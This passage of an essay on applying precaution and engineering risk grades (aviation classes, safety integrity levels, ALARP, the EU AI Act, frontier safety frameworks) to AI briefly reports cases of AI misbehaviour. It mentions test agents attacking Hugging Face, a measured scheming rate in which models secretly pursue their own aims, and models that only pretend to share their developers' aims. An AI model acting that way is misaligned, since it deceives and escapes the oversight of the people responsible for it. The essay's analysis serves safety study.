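| Margin of safety | The developer restricts the model well before its test results reach a level known to be dangerous |
| Best available technology | The developer uses the best safeguards that exist, unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk |
| Prohibitory | The developer may not release the model unless it can show that there is no appreciable risk |

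Critics argue that weak versions of the precautionary principle are trivial, because no reasonable person demands certainty before taking precautions, and that strong versions are irrational, because they contradict themselves. Steel (2014) calls this the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. But some people do demand certainty. Sunstein cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step against global warming until scientists were sure it was a problem.

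### An argument for safeguards before proof

The case for precaution with AI can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some failures of AI systems would be severe and irreversible.
2. Developers can't safely discover the limits of those systems by trial and error.
3. Evidence about those failures will be incomplete beforehand.
4. Therefore, safeguards against them should not wait for proof.

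Many AI failures are neither severe nor irreversible. A bank may be able to reverse a payment to a forger. A death from a missed tumour is irreversible, but one hospital's classifier can harm only a limited number of patients. The argument for precaution concerns larger harms, such as a pathogen that someone makes with a model's help. The evidence that such harms could occur comes from test results, smaller incidents and reasoning about what stronger models could do. But publishing a model for anyone to download is irreversible, and a developer may do it long before any harm occurs.

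"Irreversible" is also less precise than it sounds. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* objects that Steel in effect uses the word for damage that takes a long time to recover from, without specifying how long. It is therefore unclear whether the loss of a power grid that takes a year to rebuild would count as irreversible.

The distinction between recoverable and irreversible errors matters because people can correct the recoverable ones. *SIGMA* (2026) includes written principles for a model's own conduct, under which the model should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variation in outcomes when the consequences might be irreversible. A developer could apply the same reasoning when deciding whether to release a model.

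### Learning from small failures

People make most technologies safer by using them and correcting what goes wrong. In *Trial Without Error*, a letter dated a few days after the Three Mile Island accident, Wildavsky (1979) argued that banning trials that came without guarantees would have stopped the steam engine. First versions are rarely reliable, and later ones improve because engineers have found the faults. With fewer trials, engineers find fewer faults, so more remain.

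Wildavsky contrasted anticipation, preventing harms before they occur, with resilience, the capacity to overcome them afterwards. He wanted a balance between the two and warned that guarding against every conceivable danger becomes so expensive that small organisations can't compete. A few large ones then carry most of the risk and respond to it in the same way, so an unexpected failure is more likely to be catastrophic. A costly AI rule could have this effect if it left only three developers in business, all relying on the same safeguards.

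AI developers make a similar case for gradual deployment. OpenAI, for example, has long argued that releasing models in steps lets it learn from real use and gives people time to adapt before a stronger model arrives. Real use can reveal failures too rare to appear in a test, because a popular service may handle a million conversations a day.

These small failures are useful only if somebody notices them and they have something in common with the large ones. A chatbot's rude answers are easy to notice, but they are little guide to whether it would help someone make a pathogen. Gradual release also begins too late to help with accidents during internal tests, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Still, both companies recovered from this error, and OpenAI changed its safeguards because of it, as Wildavsky would have expected.

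In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) considered a situation so precarious that the slightest error could spread through the whole system and cause catastrophe. People would then need to anticipate the difficulties from which they couldn't recover. In *Searching for Safety*, Wildavsky likewise agrees that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, though he considers resilience usually better. His case against precaution is therefore convincing for mislabelled scans, mistaken payments and stalled cars, where people can limit the damage and try again, but much weaker where they might not recover from the first failure.

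### Acting on incomplete evidence

Evidence about rare and extreme failures will almost certainly be incomplete, but so is the evidence about nearly everything else. Without a minimum standard of evidence, people could use that incompleteness to justify precautions against any danger they can imagine.

Such a standard can be hard to apply. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes this problem in the separate debate over protecting AI systems that might be able to suffer. There, precaution applies once the probability of sentience is significant, but nobody can confidently say whether a given system meets that threshold. Dangerous abilities are easier to assess because developers can at least test whether a model completes a task, but they still can't convert the test score into a probability of catastrophe.

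Toxicologists deal with a similar gap by taking the exposure that was acceptable in animal experiments and dividing it by a default factor, usually 100, to set a limit for people. The factor allows for what they don't know about the differences between animals and humans, and they can replace it when they have better data. AI developers can also leave a margin, but they have no quantity like a dose to divide.

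Sunstein suggests matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence telling the public, and still stronger evidence controls. A developer could respond to early signs of a dangerous ability in the same way. This approach works best if evidence builds up gradually, and it fails if a catastrophe is the first clear evidence of harm.

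The argument therefore holds for a limited class of failures, and its conclusion is close to the Rio wording. For these failures, a lack of proof that the danger is real is not a good reason to reject precautions. But the argument doesn't show which safeguards to use or how much to spend on them.

### When every option carries a risk

Sunstein mainly argues against a much stronger rule that requires governments to regulate any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He objects that regulating and doing nothing both create possible risks, so the rule forbids every option.

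Suppose the hospital is deciding whether to use its classifier. The classifier may miss a tumour on an unusual scan, but without it an overworked radiologist may miss one, or may not read the scan for three weeks. Both choices carry a possible risk to health, so the strong rule forbids both.

In Sunstein's view, people find this rule workable only because they overlook some of the risks. They dislike losses more than they value equal gains, they worry more about unfamiliar dangers, and they pay most attention to risks that easily come to mind. For example, a newspaper can more easily find and interview a patient whose tumour the classifier missed than identify one whom the classifier would have saved if the hospital had bought it.

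Safeguards can also do harm directly. Steel discusses antibiotics given before surgery, which prevent infections but can encourage resistant bacteria. Wildavsky argued, according to the website Contemporary Thinkers, that banning slightly toxic chemicals with long records of use might lead people to switch to chemicals they know much less about. Similarly, if a regulator withdrew an old AI model with known faults, its users could move overnight to a new one whose faults are less well known. Safeguards for AI can also block legitimate work or, like OpenAI's package service, create new ways to fail.

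Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein attacks a rule few of them support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that most wordings require a severe danger, and that the risks of acting and not acting are rarely equal. For the hospital they may be nearly equal, so it should simply compare how many tumours each option would miss. They are far from equal for a developer if waiting would delay a slightly better chatbot but deploying it could help someone release a pathogen. The choice is harder if the same model could also speed up vaccine research.

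Requiring a minimum standard of evidence doesn't fully answer Sunstein's objection that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. As Steel explains, the contradiction returns whenever the evidence that the precaution would cause harm meets the same standard.

### Restricting the principle

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner responded in 2006 by narrowing the principle. He began with the maximin rule, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used everywhere, this rule is far too cautious. If one option pays 7 or 6 and another pays 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore applied it only under four conditions, which he adapted from the philosopher John Rawls:

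- People can't estimate the probabilities, or their estimates are very insecure.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have unacceptable possible outcomes.
- The threats are realistic.

A developer may have to decide whether to publish a model that might help someone make a weapon or keep it on its own servers. If the threat is credible, nobody can estimate its probability, and publication would bring only modest extra benefits, Gardiner's rule favours keeping the model on the servers. Researchers who need to study and modify the model may consider those benefits too large for the rule to apply. Gardiner thinks there is also real disagreement about whether the rule's conditions hold for climate change.

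Steel objects that when this version's conditions hold, many other decision rules give the same answer, so the principle offers little help with the difficult trade-offs that regulators usually face. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes that Gardiner has found a core that fits people's intuitions about precaution, and argues that a variety of practices from navigation fit those intuitions better.

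Steel's solution is proportionality, which means that the precaution should match the plausibility and severity of the threat. He divides it into consistency and efficiency. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. Efficiency means choosing the cheapest consistent precaution.

For example, a regulator might restrict any activity that credible evidence suggests could cause a catastrophe, which could include publishing a dangerous model. This restriction is consistent unless equally good evidence suggests that keeping the model on the developer's servers could also cause a catastrophe. A total ban might be consistent too, but if both measures would prevent the catastrophe, the regulator should choose the cheaper one.

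IATP's *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* had already listed proportionality among the principle's basic concepts, along with a willingness to act before scientific proof. The European Commission's 2000 guidance requires officials to examine the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting, and Sunstein himself calls it generally sensible. He and Steel therefore disagree less about moderate precaution than the dispute over the strong rule suggests.

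Proportionality still requires people to agree on what counts as a catastrophe. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Steel considers climate change potentially catastrophic because it could severely harm many millions of people. He doesn't apply the word to a carbon tax estimated to cut global output by 1 to 3.5 percent by 2050. The reviewer accepts that these examples look clear but finds no general standard for comparing a health catastrophe with an economic one.

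The review also warns that Steel's approach may count the same harm more than once, because it calls for caution in both the science and the decision. Suppose evaluators double their estimate of a model's danger to be safe, and a regulator then applies a fivefold margin. The result is a tenfold margin that neither of them chose. The evaluators could prevent this by reporting their best estimate separately from their margin.

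### The value of being able to withdraw a release

A simple example shows when precaution pays. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 5 percent chance that it has a dangerous flaw. If the developer publishes the model now, nobody can recall the copies, and a flaw costs 500. The expected value is

2 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = 20 − 25 = −5.

The developer could instead wait for one period, learn whether the model is sound, and release it only if it is. Waiting gives up the first period's benefits and has an expected value of 0.95 × 10, or 9.5.

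It could also offer the model from its own servers and withdraw it if the flaw appears. Suppose it always notices a flaw by the end of the first period, after losses of 20. The expected value is

10 − 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 10 = 10 − 1 + 9.5 = 18.5.

| Choice | Result if sound | Result if flawed | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 20 | −480 | −5 |
| Wait, then release if sound | 10 | 0 | 9.5 |
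| Host, then withdraw if flawed | 20 | −10 | 18.5 |

Hosting the model is worth 23.5 more than publishing it, because a hosted model can be withdrawn. Economists call this difference an option value. Publishing may have advantages, since anyone can study and adapt the model, but it would have to yield 21.75 a period, more than twice as much as hosting, to make up the difference.

The result depends mostly on whether the developer notices the flaw in time. If not, the model keeps running and the outcome is as bad as if the developer had published the model. If the developer has a probability d of noticing the flaw and withdrawing the model in time, hosting is worth −5 + 23.5d, which is better than waiting only if d is above about 62 percent. If the loss from an unnoticed flaw is 5,000 instead of 500, d has to be above about 96 percent.

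Even 62 percent may be hard to reach, because the developer has to detect the flaw, decide to withdraw the model, and succeed in withdrawing it. If the chances of completing these steps in turn are 90, 80, and 95 percent, d is only about 68 percent. OpenAI did not link its agents to the Hugging Face attack until a week after it had ended. Withdrawal would also be useless if a thief had copied the model from the developer's servers.

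A developer that waits may still not learn whether its model is flawed. If its tests find only 80 percent of flaws and the developer then publishes the model, the value of waiting falls from 9.5 to 4.6. Wildavsky's argument applies here because some flaws may appear only when people use the model.

The example also counts everyone's losses. If the developer would bear only a tenth of the losses from a flaw, publishing is worth 20 − 2.5, or 17.5, to the developer. It would then rather publish than wait, even though the expected result for everyone together is negative.

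The example assumes a known 5 percent chance of a flaw, so it is closer to prevention than to precaution. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017) notes that people generally reserve the principle for cases where they can't assign probabilities or make accurate predictions. If the developer is certain to notice a flaw in time, it hardly needs the 5 percent figure, because hosting is better than waiting whenever the chance of a flaw is below 50 percent. But if it notices only 80 percent of flaws in time, hosting is better only when that chance is below about 9 percent, so the developer needs a fairly accurate estimate, which it may not have.

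The worst outcome is −480 for both hosting and publishing, so if nobody can estimate either probability, Gardiner's rule would favour waiting, provided the tests are certain to find the flaw. If the tests can miss it, releasing the model later could also end in disaster, and the only way to rule that out is never to release it. Whether his rule supports never releasing the model depends on how much people care about the benefits they would lose. They might give up a slightly better chatbot, but not a model that finds new treatments for cancer.

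## Matching safeguards to the severity of a failure

In established industries, the worse a failure would be, the rarer engineers require it to be. They apply this rule using estimates of how often a valve sticks or a sensor fails, but nobody can say how likely a powerful model is to cause a catastrophe.

### The aviation scale

*System Design and Analysis* (2024), US Federal Aviation Administration guidance on the systems in airliners, sorts failures into five classes and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for four of them.

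| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | What the limit means in service |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | None | |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 | May happen during the life of each aircraft |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | Unlikely on any one aircraft, but may happen several times across many |
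| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | May happen a few times across all aircraft of the type |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | Should never happen to any aircraft of the type |

The one-in-a-billion figure comes from the certification of Concorde. The British authorities wanted catastrophic failures, counted across all the aircraft's systems, to happen no more than once in 10 million hours. Analysing every hazard jointly was impractical, so they assumed there were at most 100 ways for such a failure to happen and gave each an equal share of the allowed rate.

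Suppose 1,000 aircraft of one type each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, or 90 million hours in total. A possible catastrophic failure at the limit of one in a billion per flight hour has about a 9 percent chance of happening in that time. If the aircraft had 100 such possible failures, the fleet could expect nine accidents. The FAA has kept its probability limits since the 1970s because aircraft designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service, and it doesn't treat the limits as goals for the accident rate.

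As a rule, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, no matter how far its calculated probability falls below the required limit. A low calculated probability also counts for little if experience shows that the failure can happen.

Backups get special attention because they can fail unnoticed. If a hidden failure and one further failure would together be catastrophic, the chance that the hidden one is already present may not exceed 1 in 1,000. With the hidden failure present, the further failure may happen no more than about once in 100,000 hours. A design exactly at both limits would still be unacceptable, because 1/1,000 × 1/100,000 gives one catastrophe in 100 million hours, ten times the permitted rate of one in a billion.

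### Safety integrity levels

Chemical plants, railways and many other industries grade the safeguard instead of the failure, using IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electrical and electronic safety systems. The standard has four safety integrity levels, or SILs (IEC, 2022). Each level applies to a complete safety function, such as opening a valve within two seconds when the pressure in a vessel reaches 2.6 bar. The sensor, control logic and valve must therefore meet the target for that level together.

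| Level | Factor by which the safeguard reduces the risk | Chance that it fails when needed | Dangerous failures per hour, if needed often |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10 to 100 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 100 to 1,000 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1,000 to 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
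| SIL 4 | 10,000 to 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

The equipment maker Pepperl+Fuchs explains that the third column is for safeguards needed no more than once a year. The National Academies suggest that traffic lights might need level 1 and an airliner's electronic flight controls level 4.

Suppose a pump at a waterworks adds sodium hydroxide to drinking water to make it less acidic. Too much would burn people. About once every ten years, the controller fails and leaves the pump running too fast. A separate safeguard measures the water's acidity and cuts the pump's power if the reading is outside the safe range. The standard doesn't specify how often a dangerous dose may reach the public, so the company and its regulator decide that they can tolerate one in 20,000 years.

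The safeguard must reduce the frequency by a factor of 20,000 / 10, or 2,000, so it may fail in at most 1 of every 2,000 demands (occasions on which it has to act). This probability, 0.0005, is in the band for level 3.

How the company reaches 0.0005 depends partly on how often it tests the safeguard. A failed cut-off looks the same as a working one until somebody tests it or needs it. If hidden failures happen at a rate λ and the company tests at intervals of T, each failure stays hidden for half an interval on average. PR electronics, which sells safety equipment, gives the resulting chance of failure on demand for a simple system as

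λT / 2.

If the cut-off fails once in 100 years and the company tests it every year, the result is 0.01 × 1 / 2 = 0.005, or 1 in 200, which is only level 2. If each test finds any failure, monthly tests lower the result to about 1 in 2,400, which meets the target. The formula applies to parts that wear out. A learned model that misreads a certain kind of input has done so since its first day, so testing it monthly instead of yearly with the same examples won't help.

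### What a run without failures can prove

Without a formula for wear, a developer might simply run the system many times and count the failures. Suppose it fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5 percent when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the developer can therefore be 95 percent confident that

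p ≤ 3/n.

To show that the waterworks safeguard fails in fewer than 1 of 2,000 demands, engineers need to see it work on about 6,000 demands. Real demands come once in ten years, so this would take about 60,000 years. Engineers can instead create the demands, for example by holding the sensor in a strong solution.

Testing cannot show with 95% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours, because that would take about three billion hours without a failure, or 342,000 years. A fleet of 2,500 driverless cars running day and night would need 137 years. A single failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

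Aircraft engineers can show that a system rarely fails by testing its parts. If two independent units each fail about once in 32,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour only about once in a billion hours. Showing that each unit is this reliable takes about 95,000 hours of testing, which is practical when several units are tested at once. But multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if no single cause can make both units fail.

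The 3/n bound also assumes that the future resembles the trials. Trials in dry weather reveal little about how a car will drive in snow. The National Academies point out that a system working in an open world, which nobody has fully mapped and modelled, will inevitably meet something new. The system also changes as the developer updates it. If the developer replaces the driving model every six months, the fleet of 2,500 cars collects about 11 million hours on each version, enough to show a failure rate below about 1 in 3.7 million hours. The developer can carry over some confidence from the previous version, but only by arguing that the update didn't make anything worse.

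The assumption fails when there is an adversary. Suppose one invoice wording in a million fools the paying agent. The company would probably see no failures in 100,000 random tests, and honest suppliers would rarely cause one. But a forger who finds that wording can use it on every invoice. The failure rate then depends on how hard forgers search and how quickly the company notices, so no number of random tests can bound it.

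### Can AI have integrity levels?

These methods already suit ordinary software poorly because its failures are systematic rather than random, which was also Khlaaf's objection to FMEA. For example, if two parts of a program overwrite each other's result, the error recurs whenever the timing is the same.

Integrity levels were meant to cover systematic failures as well as random hardware failures. According to IEC, designers in the 1970s concentrated on the random ones, and the levels were introduced because systematic failures were important too. The IEC overview cites a British study of 34 incidents involving control systems. Mistakes in the specification were the primary cause of 44 percent of the incidents, and about 65 percent of the failures were already in the system before it entered service.

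For software, a higher level mainly means stricter working methods. Developers specify each function precisely, analyse the code, prove some of its properties and test it more thoroughly. They can't measure a failure rate of one in 100 million hours, but they have reason to expect that careful work leaves fewer faults.

Khlaaf sees two obstacles to extending this to AI. First, nobody can quantify a learned model's new and unpredictable failures well enough to compare them with a tolerable risk. Second, many of the stricter methods don't work on learned models. A developer can inspect every line of a training program and still not know what the model will do, because the program determines only how the model learns. The methods remain useful for the software around the model. Khlaaf mentions a case in which a coding error produced a value that was not a number, which caused uncontrolled acceleration.

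Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) make the case for AI integrity levels in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think the levels that AI developers already set for themselves could be an equivalent of safety integrity levels (SILs), and they would like industry standards for the individual hazards within those levels. Carmakers have such a standard, with its own integrity levels. They acknowledge long-standing reservations about SILs and expect many quantitative methods to struggle with AI, so their position is closer to Khlaaf's than it first appears. Their main argument is that shared levels would make it clearer what each developer is doing and how it measures success.

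The equivalence is loose, though. A SIL grades how reliably a safeguard works, while the developers' levels mostly grade how dangerous a model is, so they are closer to the aviation classes. A standard would still have to establish how much a given safeguard reduces the risk.

One result suggests that AI safeguards have far to go. OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method cut scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 percent to under 1 percent. A little more than a tenfold reduction would barely reach the lowest safety integrity level (SIL 1). Even this comparison is generous, because the rate of scheming in tests is not the chance of failure in a real emergency.

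Regulators can also require a safeguard without specifying a probability of failure. The FAA exempts some evacuation equipment and emergency lighting from its scale because evacuations vary too much to estimate the probabilities. Instead, it requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations. An AI rule could similarly require that the waterworks cut-off be separate from any learned model, without requiring an estimate of how often the model fails.

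### Risk matrices

Many organisations that lack good probability estimates use a risk matrix, a grid with bands of probability on one side and bands of severity on the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Matrices are quick to fill in and easy to explain, but they can rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

Suppose the company whose agent makes payments divides its risk matrix at probabilities of 1 and 10 percent a year, and at losses of $10,000 and $100,000. If a failure falls in the middle range for both, the company rates it medium. If the losses are in the same range but the probability is above 10 percent, it rates the failure high.

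| Hazard | Probability a year | Loss | Expected loss | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an invoice twice | 11% | $11,000 | $1,210 | High |
| The agent pays a forged invoice | 9% | $90,000 | $8,100 | Medium |

The company would deal with the double payment first, although the forgery's expected loss is almost seven times as large. Moving the lines would fix this pair but create the same problem elsewhere, because hazards with equal expected losses lie along a curve, which a grid of straight lines can't match. When two adjacent cells have different ratings, a hazard just inside the lower-rated cell can be much more severe than one just inside the higher-rated cell.

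The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox proved in 2008 that such errors can make a matrix worse than useless. In one of his examples, probability and severity both run from 0 to 1, the matrix splits each at 0.5, and the severity of every hazard is 0.75 minus its probability. A hazard with a probability of 0.1 and a severity of 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.065, and the matrix rates it medium because its severity is in the upper half. Another with a probability of 0.35 and a severity of 0.4 has an expected loss of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low because neither value is in the upper half. Every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected loss than every hazard rated low, so ranking the hazards at random would be better than using the matrix.

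Risk matrices are misleading when common failures are mild and the worst ones are rare, which is often the case with AI. Wide probability bands add to the problem. In an example from Khlaaf, the probability that a language model produces biased text is "occasional", a band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, so two hazards in that band could differ in probability almost a hundredfold. A matrix may still be useful for starting a discussion, but a company that has even rough figures for probability and severity should multiply them instead.

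The FAA also draws its scale as a grid, but uses it to check each failure against the limit for its class rather than to rank failures against each other.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A limit gives a company no reason to reduce risk further once it has met it. British safety law therefore also requires companies to reduce risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Risks fall into three bands. Those in the top band are intolerable whatever the benefit, and those in the bottom band are so small that companies need do little more about them. In between, a company may run the risk only if reducing it further would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. As a guide, Britain's Health and Safety Executive puts the top of the middle band at a yearly chance of death of 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for the public, and the bottom at 1 in a million for both.

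"Grossly" makes the test stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits. Suppose a second reading of the X-rays that the classifier marked clear would cost a hospital $500,000 a year and prevent harm worth $300,000. Under an ordinary comparison, the hospital could refuse it. If gross disproportion begins at three times the benefit, the hospital must add the second reading, because it costs less than $900,000. It could still refuse a third reading that cost another $500,000 and prevented harm worth only $20,000. The law doesn't fix the multiple, so the hospital would have to justify using three.

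Feakins and colleagues apply the test to catastrophic AI risk. They note that the severity of a model ending humanity would appear to be infinite, so no probability above zero would be low enough. They suggest ALARP as a solution, because it would let a developer release the model once further safeguards were grossly disproportionate to the improvement. This only works if the catastrophe is first given a finite value. If the harm is infinite, so is the benefit of making it slightly less likely, and no safeguard can be disproportionate to that.

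### How the EU AI Act grades systems

The EU AI Act grades AI systems mainly by their use. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes four tiers. The Act prohibits unacceptable uses, such as social scoring, and allows high-risk systems onto the market only if they meet a long list of requirements. Limited-risk systems must meet transparency requirements. For example, a chatbot must disclose that it is a machine unless this is obvious. Minimal-risk systems, which include spam filters and most other AI systems, have no mandatory duties under the Act.

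The four risk tiers are coarse. Software that marks exams and software that protects a gas supply are both in the high-risk tier, although their worst failures differ greatly in severity. Finer grading happens within that tier, under Article 9.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act requires the provider to identify foreseeable risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse, for as long as the system is in use. The provider must first eliminate or reduce these risks through design as far as is technically feasible. It must then add controls for the risks it can't eliminate, and give users information and, where appropriate, training. Safety engineers use much the same order of preference. Under Article 9(5), the provider must judge the residual risk acceptable both for each hazard and for the system as a whole.

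Teichmann reads the Act as following the three ALARP bands. Prohibited uses are intolerable, high-risk uses are tolerable if the provider has reduced the risk until further reduction would be grossly disproportionate, and the rest are broadly acceptable. A system whose risk stays unacceptable despite state-of-the-art measures shouldn't be deployed. The comparison explains the Act's structure, but the Act's phrase "technically feasible" doesn't mention cost. If a provider left out a feasible safeguard because it was expensive, a court might read the Act more strictly than Teichmann does.

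The Act also doesn't define "acceptable". It requires providers to test against metrics and probability thresholds they set in advance, but it supplies no numbers. Thresholds are hardest to set for non-physical harms. The Act counts discrimination and loss of privacy as risks alongside death and injury but, as Teichmann observes, gives no threshold for acceptable bias. Standards bodies and regulators will have to define what is acceptable. The high-risk duties don't apply before December 2027, so no provider has yet had to defend its thresholds.

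### One model in three uses

Suppose a town's hospital uses a language model to draft letters to suppliers and help sort emergency patients, and the waterworks uses the same model to operate its pump.

| Use | Worst likely failure | Tier under the EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting letters | A supplier receives a wrong date or price | Minimal |
| Sorting emergency patients | A patient who needs immediate treatment waits and dies | High |
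| Operating the pump | A dangerous dose reaches thousands of homes | High, if the model counts as a safety component of the water supply |

For the letters, it is enough that a clerk reads each draft before sending it and that the model can't send email itself. Nobody needs to estimate a failure rate, because a wrong price is easy to correct. But the grade applies only to these letters, so the hospital has to do a new assessment if it starts using the model for letters that tell patients how to take their medicines.

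Suppose the hospital sees 36,500 emergency patients a year, and 365 of them need immediate treatment. If the model sorted patients on its own and told 2 percent of those 365 to wait, about seven a year would be in danger. By the 3/n bound, the hospital needs 150 urgent cases with no misses to show that the miss rate is below 2 percent, which takes about five months. To show that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, it would need 6,000 such cases, which would take more than 16 years. The hospital therefore can't rely on tests alone to justify letting the model decide.

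The hospital can also make the system safer through its design. A nurse could set each patient's priority before seeing the model's answer, and the software could let the model raise that priority but never lower it. If the model then misses an urgent case, the patient is no worse off than with the nurse alone. The model could still raise the priority of too many patients. If it wrongly did so for 5 percent of them, there would be about five extra urgent cases a day, which could delay treatment for the real ones. The hospital would have to measure how often this happens and staff for it.

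At the waterworks, the old controller failed once in ten years, and a level 3 cut-off was enough. Suppose a language model replaces that controller and sets a dangerous dose once a month. The cut-off would then have to act 12 times a year. If it broke, it would be needed in a real emergency within weeks, so engineers would grade it by failures per hour. Limiting dangerous doses to one in 20,000 years, or about 175 million hours, would require a much better cut-off, at level 4, only because the company had chosen a less reliable controller.

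The waterworks would do better to keep the old controller and let the model suggest a dose, which the controller accepts only if it falls within a narrow, safe range. The model's mistakes then waste some chemical but don't endanger anyone. As before, the cut-off has to act only when the controller fails, so level 3 is enough, and the waterworks doesn't need to know how often the model fails. The cut-off should have its own sensor, and no model output should be able to switch it off.

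### Dangers in the model itself

Grading by use can miss a danger that doesn't depend on the customer's purpose. A model that drafts letters may also be able to break into computer systems, and someone who steals a copy could use it for that. The agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't serving any customer, because OpenAI was still testing them. Feakins and colleagues begin their example safety argument with two such hazards: a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

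Khlaaf wants a separate assessment for each application, and would point to aviation, where regulators approve a particular design of aircraft against particular requirements and have no procedure for approving vehicles in general. Grading the model also requires deciding what to grade. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only once it could cause billions of dollars in damage, and who should decide.

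The two kinds of grading inform different decisions. The hospital needs the first kind to decide how carefully its clerk should read the letters, but the developer can't use that grade to decide how well to guard the model against theft. The EU AI Act partly reflects this distinction in its separate rules for general-purpose models.

Small harms can also add up across customers. Suppose 10,000 companies use one model for minor tasks, and a flaw in an update costs each of them $5,000 on the same morning. Each company may have been right to rate its own use as low-risk, but together they would lose $50 million.

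## How frontier AI developers choose their safeguards

The developer of a general-purpose model can't leave it to customers to grade the model's risks, because each customer sees only its own use. The leading developers therefore publish rules that require stronger safeguards for models with more dangerous abilities. Anthropic adopted the first such rules in September 2023. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, lists twelve companies with such rules by December 2025. METR found that nine of them defined capability thresholds, nine set conditions for halting deployment, and eight set conditions for halting development.

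### From a threat to a safeguard

Developers start by describing a route to severe harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. One route might begin with someone who has an undergraduate science degree and wants to spread a known pathogen. Most such people would fail, because laboratory work goes wrong in ways a beginner can't diagnose. The developer asks whether a model could help them overcome those obstacles.

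At OpenAI, a model reaches the High capability threshold for biology if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. The fixed year matters because fairly small improvements from one model to the next can compound into a large one. For example, if each year's model made a novice 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the previous year's did, the chance of success after five years would be 7.6 times as high (1.5^5).

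Developers then test the model. They can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about why a harmless experiment failed. A low score can show that the model is below the threshold, but a high score doesn't prove that it is above, so OpenAI follows up with experts and more expensive tests.

The test also needs a margin, because people find better ways to use a model after its release. Suppose the danger begins at a score of about 70 percent, and better tools usually add 15 points within a year. The developer should then act at 55 percent. Anthropic's first policy set a sixfold margin in computing power. The company dropped that figure in October 2024 because it couldn't predict confidently how large the margin should be. OpenAI has used a simpler rule, treating a model as over a threshold when it can't rule this out.

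Developers apply safeguards when a model crosses the threshold. If the threshold concerns help with known weapons, Anthropic uses a set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Classifiers block dangerous requests, though vetted users can get exemptions, and Anthropic rewards outsiders who find ways past the classifiers. Security controls protect the model from theft, because a thief could run it without the classifiers.

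Finally, the developer judges the residual risk. OpenAI considers how large and how probable the remaining harm is. It records why it accepts the risk and which foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. But its framework sets no numerical limit like the one-in-a-billion limit for airliners, so two careful people could read the same evidence and disagree about whether to release the model.

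### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers models from its Google DeepMind laboratory, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is in its second version. The table's entry on who approves releases at Google relies on a third-party summary, ConductAtlas' *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*.

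| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; sabotage by misaligned AI; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; hacking; manipulation; misalignment and automated AI research |
| Levels | One threshold for each danger | High and Critical | Critical Capability Levels, with Tracked Capability Levels in some areas |
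| Safeguards | ASL-3 or better for weapons; monitoring, testing and published risk reports for the rest | At High, before deployment; at Critical, during development too | Security and deployment measures, some of them before a critical level |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The company, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | An internal governance body, which must approve a safety case |
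| If safeguards fall short | A delay is compulsory only in certain competitive situations | No deployment until the company has reduced the risk enough | No broad deployment without approval |

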